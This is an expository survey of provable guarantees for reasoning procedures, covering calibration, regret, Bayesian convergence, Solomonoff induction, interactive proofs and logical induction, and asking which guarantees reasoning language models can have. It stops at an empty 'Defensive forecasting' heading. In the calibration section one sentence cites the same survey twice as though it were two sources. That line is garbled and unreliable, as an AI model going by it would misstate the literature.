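# Provable guarantees for reasoning procedures, and whether reasoning models can have them

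## What a guarantee about a reasoning procedure states

A reasoning procedure is a rule for turning questions or evidence into predictions, probabilities or answers. Statisticians, logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about many such rules. Some concern Bayesian forecasters, who spread probability over rival hypotheses and revise it as data arrive. Others concern forecasters whose probabilities must match observed frequencies on any sequence of events, or programs that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. More recently, researchers have looked for similar theorems about large language models, which are trained on text and now answer hard questions after writing out long reasoning.

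Here, a guarantee is a theorem that a procedure has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. A good track record is weaker. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and does not guarantee that this answer is correct.

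### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee specifies a property, a procedure that has it, the assumptions, and a mode, meaning how soon, how often and for which inputs the property holds. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a guarantee for a person who reviews a claim by questioning a language model and checking its replies. The property is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, a level fixed in advance. The procedure is to accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and to reject it at the first failed check or when the rounds run out. The assumptions are numerical bounds, which the protocol's user must supply, on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in a check. The mode is that the limit δ applies to each false claim separately, whenever the review stops and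 whatever strategy the model follows.

The scheduling example shows where such an assumption can come from. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule, which must meet J requirements, is free of conflicts. She checks one requirement at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, she finds one with probability at least 1/J. Nothing the model writes can lower that probability, because she makes the random choice herself.

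Without the assumption, the theorem no longer holds, even if the protocol stays the same. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar exchange with a language model as the checker. If a flawed argument survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most $q^T$; with q = 1/2 and ten rounds, that is just under one in a thousand. But nobody has proved a value of q for a language model checker. The paper therefore claims no formal bound and tests only whether accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, this difference in accuracy collapsed, which the paper attributes to the checker lacking the knowledge to judge the arguments.

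### Modes

An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit, with no stated time by which it must hold, while a finite-sample guarantee gives a numerical bound after a stated number of steps or examples. The difference is large in practice, because replacing the first billion outputs of a procedure with nonsense would leave every purely limiting property intact. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) present an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They concede that its good properties hold either asymptotically, with poor bounds on the speed of convergence, or only in the limit, and they call the result theoretically interesting but impractical.

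A guarantee may also concern an average or each single answer. Suppose a system answers only when it is confident, and someone has proved that at most 5% of the answers it gives are wrong. The errors could be spread over all kinds of question, or they could all fall on one kind that makes up 5% of the answers, so that a user asking that kind of question would always get a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues contrast such error rates with their own bound, which limits the chance of accepting each false claim, without averaging over tasks.

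Then there is the choice between every input and inputs drawn from a distribution. Amit and colleagues call a model α-correct if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim F_\theta(x)}\left[\,y = F^*(x)\,\right] \ge \alpha,$$

where μ is a distribution of questions, $F_\theta(x)$ is the model's answer to question x, and $F^*(x)$ is the right answer. The bound is tied to μ. If users begin to ask questions from some other distribution, α no longer tells them anything. A worst-case guarantee has "for all x" in place of the draw from μ, and a change in the questions cannot undo it.

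These choices are independent of one another. For example, a forecasting theorem can hold for every possible sequence of weather and still cover only the average quality of the forecasts. Guarantees also differ in what is random. Two guarantees may both hold "with probability 95%", but in one the probability is over the checker's coin flips, and in the other it is over which question is asked.

### Calibration, regret and the forecaster who knows only the base rate

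Calibration means that about a fraction p of the claims given probability p turn out true. Höltgen (2026) gives the standard example in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*: about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should occur, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9. Under his own, broader definition, predictions $p_1,\dots,p_d$ are calibrated on a finite set of events if their sum equals the number of events that occur, even if the predictions differ. He points out that under either definition, we can infer from calibrated predictions how many of the events will happen but not which ones.

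An example in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that this limitation is serious. It rains on every odd day and never on an even one, and the paper compares forecasters who announce the following chances of rain.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | | |
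| Pattern forecaster | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cautious forecaster | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each forecast and the actual frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each forecast and that day's outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0. The base-rate forecaster, who always announces the overall frequency of rain, has a perfect calibration score but is nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The cautious forecaster fails the calibration test, but her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones without a mistake.

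Foster and Hart explain the difference by noting that the Brier score always equals the calibration score plus a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of days that received the same forecast. The base-rate forecaster has a single group, half rainy and half dry, so her 0.25 comes entirely from the refinement score. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise, especially because a forecaster who randomises can guarantee calibration for any sequence of weather while knowing nothing about weather. *On Individual Risk* (2014) similarly treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check that discredits forecasts which fail it.

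Regret is how much worse a procedure scored than the best member of a comparison set, judged afterwards. If a procedure makes 26 mistakes in 100 rounds, and the best single adviser it could have followed throughout makes 20, its regret is 6 mistakes, or 0.06 per round. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls an algorithm no-regret when, against every fixed competitor, regret per round tends to zero or below as the rounds go on. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) requires regret per round to vanish on all input sequences, including those an adversary picks. These results assume nothing about the source of the data, which makes them unusually robust. Their weakness is that regret depends on the comparison set. Over the six days above, the best constant forecast is 50%, so the base-rate forecaster has zero regret against the set of forecasters who repeat one number.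 Against a set that includes the pattern forecaster, her regret is 0.25 a day in Brier score and never shrinks.

### Convergence and coherence

A procedure converges if its probabilities or answers settle to a limit. Proving convergence does not prove that the limit is the truth, since a forecaster who always says 50% also converges. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proves that its algorithm's probability for every mathematical sentence converges. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, even if the sentence is about whole numbers and so is either true or false.

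A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and logic. The encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who assigns probability 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. If she bets at those odds, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will spend $105 and collect exactly $100 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the threat of one is a traditional argument for coherence. Coherence concerns only how probabilities fit together, so a person who is 99% sure of rain and 1% sure of dry weather each day is still coherent even if it doesn't rain for a year.

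### Soundness and completeness

When a procedure accepts or rejects claims, the relevant properties are soundness and completeness. Soundness is a checker's property of accepting no false claim, or accepting one only with a stated small probability. Completeness is the property that correct claims of a stated kind do get proved and accepted. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the formal versions for interactive proofs, in which an efficient verifier V questions a prover P of unlimited power. Write L for the set of true claims. Then

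$$\text{completeness:}\quad \exists P\ \forall x\in L:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x] \ge 1-\varepsilon_c,$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad \forall P\ \forall x\notin L:\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x] \le \varepsilon_s.$$

Their example is the claim that two graphs (networks of points and lines) differ in structure, not just in their labels. The verifier secretly picks one graph at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. Twenty independent rounds bring the chance of fooling the verifier below one in a million.

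Soundness covers every prover, however clever or dishonest, but completeness requires only that some capable prover exists, which may not be the prover in use. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark on protocols with a soundness error of at most $2^{-23}$ and a completeness error of at most $10^{-10}$. The verifier's guarantee applied to all 40 multi-round cases, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got through only 21 of them on average.

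### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, distinguishes empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts already known. Suppose someone knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, the uncertainty is empirical, and no amount of thinking will settle it. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and the person has not worked that out. More computation could then remove the uncertainty without any new observation.

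Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit that can be calculated. If A implies B, the theory requires $P(A) \le P(B)$, because B is true in every case in which A is true. Let B be the claim that the digit is odd. If the digit is in fact odd, B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore $P(1+1=2) \le P(B)$, and since the left side is 1, P(B) must also be 1. If the digit is even, the same argument applied to the negation of B shows that P(B) must be 0. A coherent reasoner can therefore never answer 50%, although a sensible person who had not done the calculation would.

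The argument about π works for every statement that the axioms settle, so full coherence requires logical omniscience, which is certainty about every consequence of what one already accepts. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary judgments of rationality. He describes a first-year student who uses a four-row truth table to check Peirce's Law, the logical truth ((p → q) → p) → p. She grows more confident with each row, and it would be odd to call her irrational for starting out unsure.

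The Dutch book argument requires the same impossible standard. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, observe that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. For example, someone who prices "the digit is odd" at 50 cents on the dollar is certain to lose to an opponent who has computed the digit. A faster computer would not help. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory, at least for theories as rich as arithmetic.

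Some Bayesians keep omniscience as an ideal to approach. Pettigrew instead develops Ian Hacking's proposal that a person is irrational only if her bets lose in every possibility she has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. By that standard the student is not irrational, and it seems the more natural standard for anyone with limited time. But as Garrabrant and colleagues stress, relaxing the law until a proof arrives does not settle what the probability should be in the meantime. They try to settle this with logical induction, which requires only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against the stated probabilities.

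### What a reasoning model does

A language model working on a mathematics problem is in much the same position as the student. The question usually contains all the information needed, and the model has to compute the answer. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. Training fixes the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Given some text, the model uses the weights to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A decoding rule then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The rule can be deterministic or random, and a random rule can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, and each later token depends on what the chain already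 contains. Inference-time compute, the computation used on a question after training, is limited by a budget of tokens, time or separate attempts. Shu and colleagues, for instance, ran their ten models at a "high" setting of reasoning effort and under time limits. The mechanism does not force the text to obey logic or the probabilities to cohere, and Baptista and colleagues write that the method comes with "limited guarantees".

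It is unclear how the older theorems would apply to reasoning models. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* revises its probabilities forever, whereas a reasoning model has fixed weights and stops when it has answered. Any asymptotic guarantee about such a model has to be stated in terms of a quantity that grows, such as the length of the chain of thought, the number of sampled answers or the amount of training data.

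A guarantee may concern the model, a wrapper around it, or its output. α-correctness is a property of the model, relative to a distribution of questions. A wrapper is a procedure built around the model, such as a rule that samples many answers and selects one, or that withholds answers below some threshold. A theorem about the wrapper may hold even when nobody can prove anything about the model. If an output includes a proof, a checker can test the claim directly, and a sound checker rejects a false claim with high probability no matter who wrote the argument. Amit and colleagues distinguish the soundness of their verifier, which holds for every input and every prover, from the model's success at convincing the verifier, which is an average over a distribution. A sound checker around a model that rarely produces valid proofs would be safe but would accept almost nothing. The question about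 reasoning models is therefore which guarantees such a system can have, and whether each one concerns the model, the wrapper, or the output.

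## Bayesian prediction: convergence to the true process

A Bayesian forecaster averages the predictions of her hypotheses about the process behind the data, giving each hypothesis a weight. If one of the hypotheses is true, a theorem limits her total error over an unlimited future. The limit depends only on the weight she initially gave the true hypothesis.

### The mixture and its error bound

Suppose the data arrive as 0s and 1s, such as dry and rainy days. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every finite string, and so to each possible next symbol. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, defines the Bayes mixture ξ over a finite or countable set of hypotheses as

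$$\xi(x_1\dots x_n) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_1\dots x_n),\qquad w_\nu>0,\quad \sum_\nu w_\nu = 1,$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of ν. Predicting with ξ amounts to updating by Bayes' rule. After each symbol, the forecaster multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose it again rains only on odd days. A forecaster gives weight 1/1000 to this alternating pattern and 999/1000 to the hypothesis that each day is a fair coin toss. Each day that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour. After ten days the odds are 1024 to 999, and she forecasts a 75% chance of rain on day 11. After twenty days she is 99.9% sure of the pattern.

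For the general bound, let μ be the true hypothesis and w its prior weight. At step t, let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to the next symbol being 1. The sum defining ξ contains the term wμ, and no other term is negative, so ξ ≥ wμ for every string. Therefore ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w).

The probability of a string is a product of step-by-step probabilities, so ln(μ/ξ) is a sum with one term per step. Given the past, the expected value of the term for step t is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence,

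$$d_t = p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t} + (1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}.$$

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives $d_t \ge 2(p_t-q_t)^2$. Adding up the steps and taking expectations over data generated by μ yields

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-q_t)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\ln\frac1w \qquad\text{for every } n.$$

Hutter's own version lacks the factor of one half because he adds the squared errors for both symbols.

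With w = 1/1000, the total is at most 3.45. Each step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 345, however long the sequence. In the rain example, the total is about 2.26, and 12 steps have errors above 0.1. The bound is loose there because it covers every process that could have had that prior weight.

The bound does not limit when errors occur, so a long run of successful forecasts does not show that the errors are over. Suppose the forecaster gives a prior weight of 1/1000 to the true process, in which rainy and dry days alternate for a million days and every day after that is dry. The remaining weight goes to permanent alternation. The forecaster will make a million perfect forecasts and then give a 99.9% chance of rain on a day that turns out dry.

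Hutter also bounds the loss from acting on the forecasts, when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. If someone who knew μ would have a total loss of L, the mixture forecaster's total loss exceeds L by at most $D+\sqrt{4LD+D^2}$, where D is at most ln(1/w). For w = 1/1000, the excess is at most about 60 when L is 100, and about 533 when L is 10,000. The bound on the excess grows with L but becomes small relative to it.

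No method can do better in every case than a bound logarithmic in the number of hypotheses. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses all $2^n$ binary strings of length n as hypotheses. For any deterministic predictor, one of these strings has the opposite symbol at every step, so the predictor makes n errors, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. An equal-weight mixture never makes more errors than this.

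### Solomonoff induction

The bound requires the true process to be in the set. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a set that contains every computable process, meaning every process whose probabilities a program can calculate. A process μ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simple processes start with more weight. Substituting this weight into the mixture bound gives Solomonoff's result, as stated in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*:

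$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(p_t-q_t)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Each bit of program therefore raises the limit on the total by about 0.35. For a sequence without randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a limit of about 1.4 prediction errors per bit of program. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, the predictor guesses wrong at most about 1,400 times over the entire sequence.

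Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A translator of 10,000 bits would add about 3,466 to the squared-error bound. The choice of language doesn't affect whether the predictions converge, but it can matter a great deal when data is limited.

Solomonoff's predictor, usually written M, is uncomputable. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) describes M as enumerable but not estimable. A computer can run more and more programs to approximate the probability of a string from below, but it can never determine how close the approximation is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the string later.

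No program can calculate M's predictions. If one could, another program could use it to print, at each step, the symbol to which M gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give each next symbol a probability of at most one half, which contradicts the bound. The same construction works against every computable predictor, so no program can succeed on all computable sequences.

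Even convergence with probability 1 permits exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik prove in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that some versions of M fail to converge on certain sequences that are random by a standard definition, Martin-Löf randomness.

Both bounds count observations but not computation, so they offer no guidance for a forecaster who lacks the time to run the programs. Logical induction addresses that situation.

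### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two forecasters, P and Q, who see the same data. It assumes that every event to which P gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the result, with Q-probability 1,

$$\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A\mid x_1\dots x_n) - Q(A\mid x_1\dots x_n)\bigr| \to 0,$$

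where A ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future. If Q is the true process, P's forecasts approach the truth even for questions such as whether it will ever rain for a hundred days in a row. A mixture that gives Q positive weight meets the condition. But the theorem is only asymptotic.

The condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a forecaster of coin tosses considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the coin is in fact fair. After r heads in n tosses, the probability she gives to heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which converges to the true value of one half. Yet at every stage she gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency is *exactly* one half, which has true probability 1, so her opinions about the whole future never converge to the truth.

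### Dawid's theorem

A coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, although coherence alone does not make her accurate. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster with a fixed probability distribution Π over everything she might observe. Each day she forecasts the chance of rain the next day, and later learns whether it rained. Someone then picks a test set of days, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one. The rule for including a day may use only information available the day before, because a rule that picked out dry days afterwards could make any forecaster look miscalibrated.

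Dawid proves that if the test set is infinite, then with Π-probability 1 the difference between the frequency of rain on the selected days and the average forecast for them tends to zero. Under Π, each forecast error has expected value zero given the past. If we divide the error on the k-th selected day by k and add up the results, the variance of the sum never exceeds $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots)=\pi^2/24$. The sum therefore converges with Π-probability 1, and a standard lemma implies that the average error tends to zero.

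The probability in this theorem is the forecaster's own, Π. Calibration on actual days requires a further assumption, for instance that Π is a mixture that gives the true process positive weight. Then any event that has probability one under Π also has probability one under the true process.

Without that assumption, the forecaster's confidence can be hard to defend. For example, the temperature in Denver might exceed his announced median on 80% of days. Because his medians already took the earlier misses into account, he must attribute the whole run to chance and still give tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding tomorrow's median. If he corrects his forecasts for past miscalibration, he abandons Π, and Dawid classes that as incoherent. Dawid thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of himself, and wrote that the result had shaken his own confidence in coherence as a universal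 standard.

In a comment on Dawid, the statistician Joseph Kadane finds the result less troubling. He argues that to write down Π, a person would have to say in advance how they would respond to every possible observation and every new meteorological theory, which no human could do. Someone who had done it might reasonably expect that, in the infinitely far future, they would learn everything there is to know about rain.

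### Whether the certainty is a defect

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the certainty is a defect. He imagines a Bayesian who sees an infinite binary sequence one bit at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. She succeeds if her probability for "periodic" eventually stays at or above one half when the sequence is periodic, and below one half when it is not.

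A Bayesian forecaster might spread half her prior over the periodic binary sequences and give the other half to the hypothesis that the bits come from a fair coin. An opponent can show her a repeating pattern until her probability that the sequence is periodic reaches one half, then irregular bits until it falls below, and repeat this forever. She never settles on an answer, although her prior gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which she fails.

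Belot shows that this set is large in a topological sense. In a game where two players take turns adding finite blocks of bits to a sequence, the second player can force a sequence on which the Bayesian fails, whatever the first player does. Belot calls such failures typical for any prior that no finite amount of data can permanently settle. He accepts that non-Bayesian methods face similar failures, but objects that Bayesians must be certain of success on a problem they can see is intractable.

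Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2016) replies that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who require this only for finite lists can allow a forecaster to doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the probabilities used in this reply support what it calls deceptive credences, and that calling such credences modest is at least problematic.

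Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, instead reject Belot's topological standard because it demands extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can always add a very long block of 1s followed by an even longer block of 0s, so in a typical sequence the frequency of 1s keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0. Someone who treated topological typicality as a guide to belief would therefore have to be almost sure that the frequency never settles.

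This seems a good reason not to read "typical" as "probable". But Dawid's theorem is still not a guarantee about actual weather without an assumption connecting Π to the true process.

### When no hypothesis is true

Hutter considers it a mild assumption that the true process is in the set, provided the set is large enough. But Solomonoff's set makes the predictor uncomputable, so a practical forecaster has to use a smaller one. Suppose she considers only coins that land heads 30% or 80% of the time, and the actual coin is fair. Her weight moves to the 30% hypothesis because it is closer to the truth in relative entropy. Her forecasts then stay wrong by 0.2, so the total squared error grows by 0.04 with every toss.

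She has at least found the better of her two hypotheses. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that Bayesians can fail even to find the best of their hypotheses. In their setting, a learner predicts a binary label using an infinite list of classifiers. One good classifier errs on 20% of examples, independently of everything else. The others are bad, and we can set their error rate at 30% by making them all right on the 40% of examples that are easy and having each guess by a separate coin flip on the 60% that are hard.

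After m examples, about 0.6m have been hard. A given bad classifier has guessed all of them correctly with probability about $2^{-0.6m}$, so one of the first $2^{0.6m}$ bad classifiers will probably have a perfect record. Under the slowly declining priors in the theorem, this classifier's prior weight is also about $2^{-0.6m}$. The good classifier has a fixed prior weight, but it made errors on a fifth of the examples, so it gives the observed labels a probability of only about $2^{-0.72m}$. Ignoring smaller terms, the bad classifier with the perfect record therefore has about $2^{0.12m}$ times as much posterior weight. It will make errors on later examples, but by then another classifier further down the list will have a perfect record and the same true error rate of 30%.

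The Bayesian learner thus remains about 10 percentage points worse than the good classifier at every large sample size. With other settings, the gap comes close to 16 points. The problem is solvable, since Grünwald and Langford give a simple non-Bayesian rule that does approach the best error rate. The Bayesian learner fails because the usual way of turning classifiers into probability models assumes that the best classifier errs equally often on all inputs. That assumption is false here, because when all the bad classifiers agree, the example is easy and their answer is certainly right.

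This example is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, half the data points lie at (0, 0), while the others have random x-values and y-values scattered around zero. The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which the model includes. But the model assumes equal noise everywhere, and with 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, the Bayesian average overfits badly. Removing the points at (0, 0) restores good predictions, even though those points lie on the correct line.

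Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to the fact that the mixture can beat every single hypothesis on logarithmic score, which rewards high probability for the observed data, and still predict y poorly. Their remedy raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η below 1, so that data change the weights more slowly. Their SafeBayes method chose η ≈ 0.4 in this experiment and largely removed the overfitting. They leave open how often such failures occur in real data. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Bayesian methods eventually select the best submodel from a finite list, but may still select arbitrarily bad ones at relatively large sample sizes.

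## Calibrated forecasting on any sequence

Dawid's theorem makes calibration certain only under the forecaster's own probabilities. A stronger guarantee would cover every possible sequence of weather, whatever its source. A forecaster who randomises can have this guarantee, but a deterministic one cannot unless the test of calibration treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

### Why a deterministic forecaster fails

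The standard counterexample is Dawid's. An opponent who knows the forecaster's rule works out each forecast in advance and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose the forecaster announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. The first ten days go as follows.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% | 44% | 50% | 45% |
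| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

It rains on none of the five days with a forecast of 50% and on all of the other five. Overall it rains half the time, which is close to the average forecast of 46%, so the failure is only obvious once we group the days by forecast.

The usual measure of this failure is the calibration error

$$E_T=\sum_p \bigl|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\bigr|,$$

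where n(p) is the number of days with forecast p, and m(p) is the number of those days on which it rained. Unlike the calibration score in the earlier umbrella example, it uses distances instead of squared distances, and it is a total instead of an average. In the table it comes to about 5.4. All days with the same forecast have the same weather, so errors never cancel, and every day adds at least one half. Any deterministic rule therefore has an error of at least T/2 after T days. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) is a survey that covers this argument; *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) likewise puts the error in proportion to T.

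Dawid had left open whether some coherent prior might be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out with a random version of the counterexample. When the forecast is p, it rains with probability f(p), where f(p) never equals p. For instance, f could add 0.5 to forecasts below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from the rest. It would then rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

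### Randomised forecasts

The opponent in these examples can predict today's forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prevent this by letting the forecaster randomise. The opponent may still know her rule and all her past forecasts, but he must choose today's weather before seeing her random choice. They prove that she can then bring her forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

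An example in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* by Qiao and Valiant (2020) helps explain the result. Suppose that the number of rainy days is at least one below what the forecasts implied on days with a 40% forecast, and at least one above on days with a 60% forecast. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 60%. If it rains, a forecast of 40% lowers her calibration error by 0.6 and a forecast of 60% raises it by 0.4. If it stays dry, a forecast of 60% lowers the error by 0.6 and a forecast of 40% raises it by 0.4. Her expected error falls by 0.1 whether or not it rains, so she doesn't need to know anything about the weather to reduce it.

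Hart's proof of the general result treats forecasting as a T-day game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. The forecaster may announce only the N values 1/(2N), 3/(2N), and so on up to (2N − 1)/(2N), so every probability is within 1/(2N) of a permitted value.

The proof starts with an easier game in which the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices he makes. Each day she calculates the probability $p_t$ of rain given the past and announces the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error $E_T/T$.

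The rest of the error comes from chance. For each permitted value d, let G(d) be the number of rainy days minus the sum of the $p_t$, over the days on which she announced d. Each day's contribution to G(d) has mean zero given the past and variance at most 1/4, so the expected size of G(d) is at most half the square root of the expected number of such days. Those numbers add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal. Therefore

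$$\frac1T\sum_d \mathbb{E}\,|G(d)| \;\le\; \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}},$$

which is at most 1/(2N) once T ≥ N³. Adding the rounding error gives an expected average error of at most 1/N.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem removes the need to know the rainmaker's strategy. In a finite game, if every strategy of the opponent has a reply with at least a certain expected payoff, then one randomised strategy achieves at least that payoff against all of them. This inference is valid because both players have finitely many strategies and may mix them at random, though Hart remarks that it looks like the fallacy of concluding from "every child has a mother" that all children have the same mother. So one forecasting strategy has an expected average error of at most 1/N against every rainmaker. The proof requires 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million days for 0.01.

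### How fast the error falls

Hart's bound means that the total error $E_T$ need not grow faster than $T^{2/3}$. His proof does not construct the strategy, but explicit, efficient methods with the same rate have existed since 1999. For a long time the best known lower bound was of order $\sqrt T$. It comes from fair coin tosses, where the number of heads after $T$ tosses typically differs from $T/2$ by an amount of order $\sqrt T$.

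Better lower bounds are hard to prove because a forecaster can cancel earlier errors with deliberately false forecasts. Qiao and Valiant describe a sequence that begins with T/3 fair coin tosses, continues with T/3 ones, and ends with T/3 zeros. Suppose the forecaster says 50% throughout the tosses and sees too few ones. When the run of ones begins, she can keep saying 50%, although she knows each outcome will be a one, until the ones and zeros balance. Her calibration error can then end at zero.

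Qiao and Valiant's adversary makes this harder by shifting the probabilities in the direction that would add to the existing error. For example, if ones have come up too often after forecasts of 50%, the adversary raises the chance of a one to 3/4, so more forecasts of 50% would increase the error. Their full construction forces an error of order $T^{0.528}$.

In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using an adversary who never looks at the forecasts. They also proved that some forecaster beats the exponent 2/3, but did not say by how much. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. The table gives a sense of scale, ignoring the unknown constants in front of each bound.

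| Bound on the total error | Source | Size at T = 1,000,000 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, $T^{2/3}$ | Foster and Vohra | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| Upper, $T^{0.66294}$ | Dai and Fishelson | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
| Lower, $T^{0.54389}$ | Dagan and colleagues | 1,800 | 0.0018 |
| Lower, $T^{0.528}$ | Qiao and Valiant | 1,500 | 0.0015 |

The true rate lies between the second and third rows. The improved upper bounds again rest on the minimax theorem, so they do not come with a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an error exponent below 2/3. But its running time grows slightly faster than $T^{3.5}$, which is more than $10^{21}$ steps for a million forecasts, again ignoring constants.

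### Defensive forecasting

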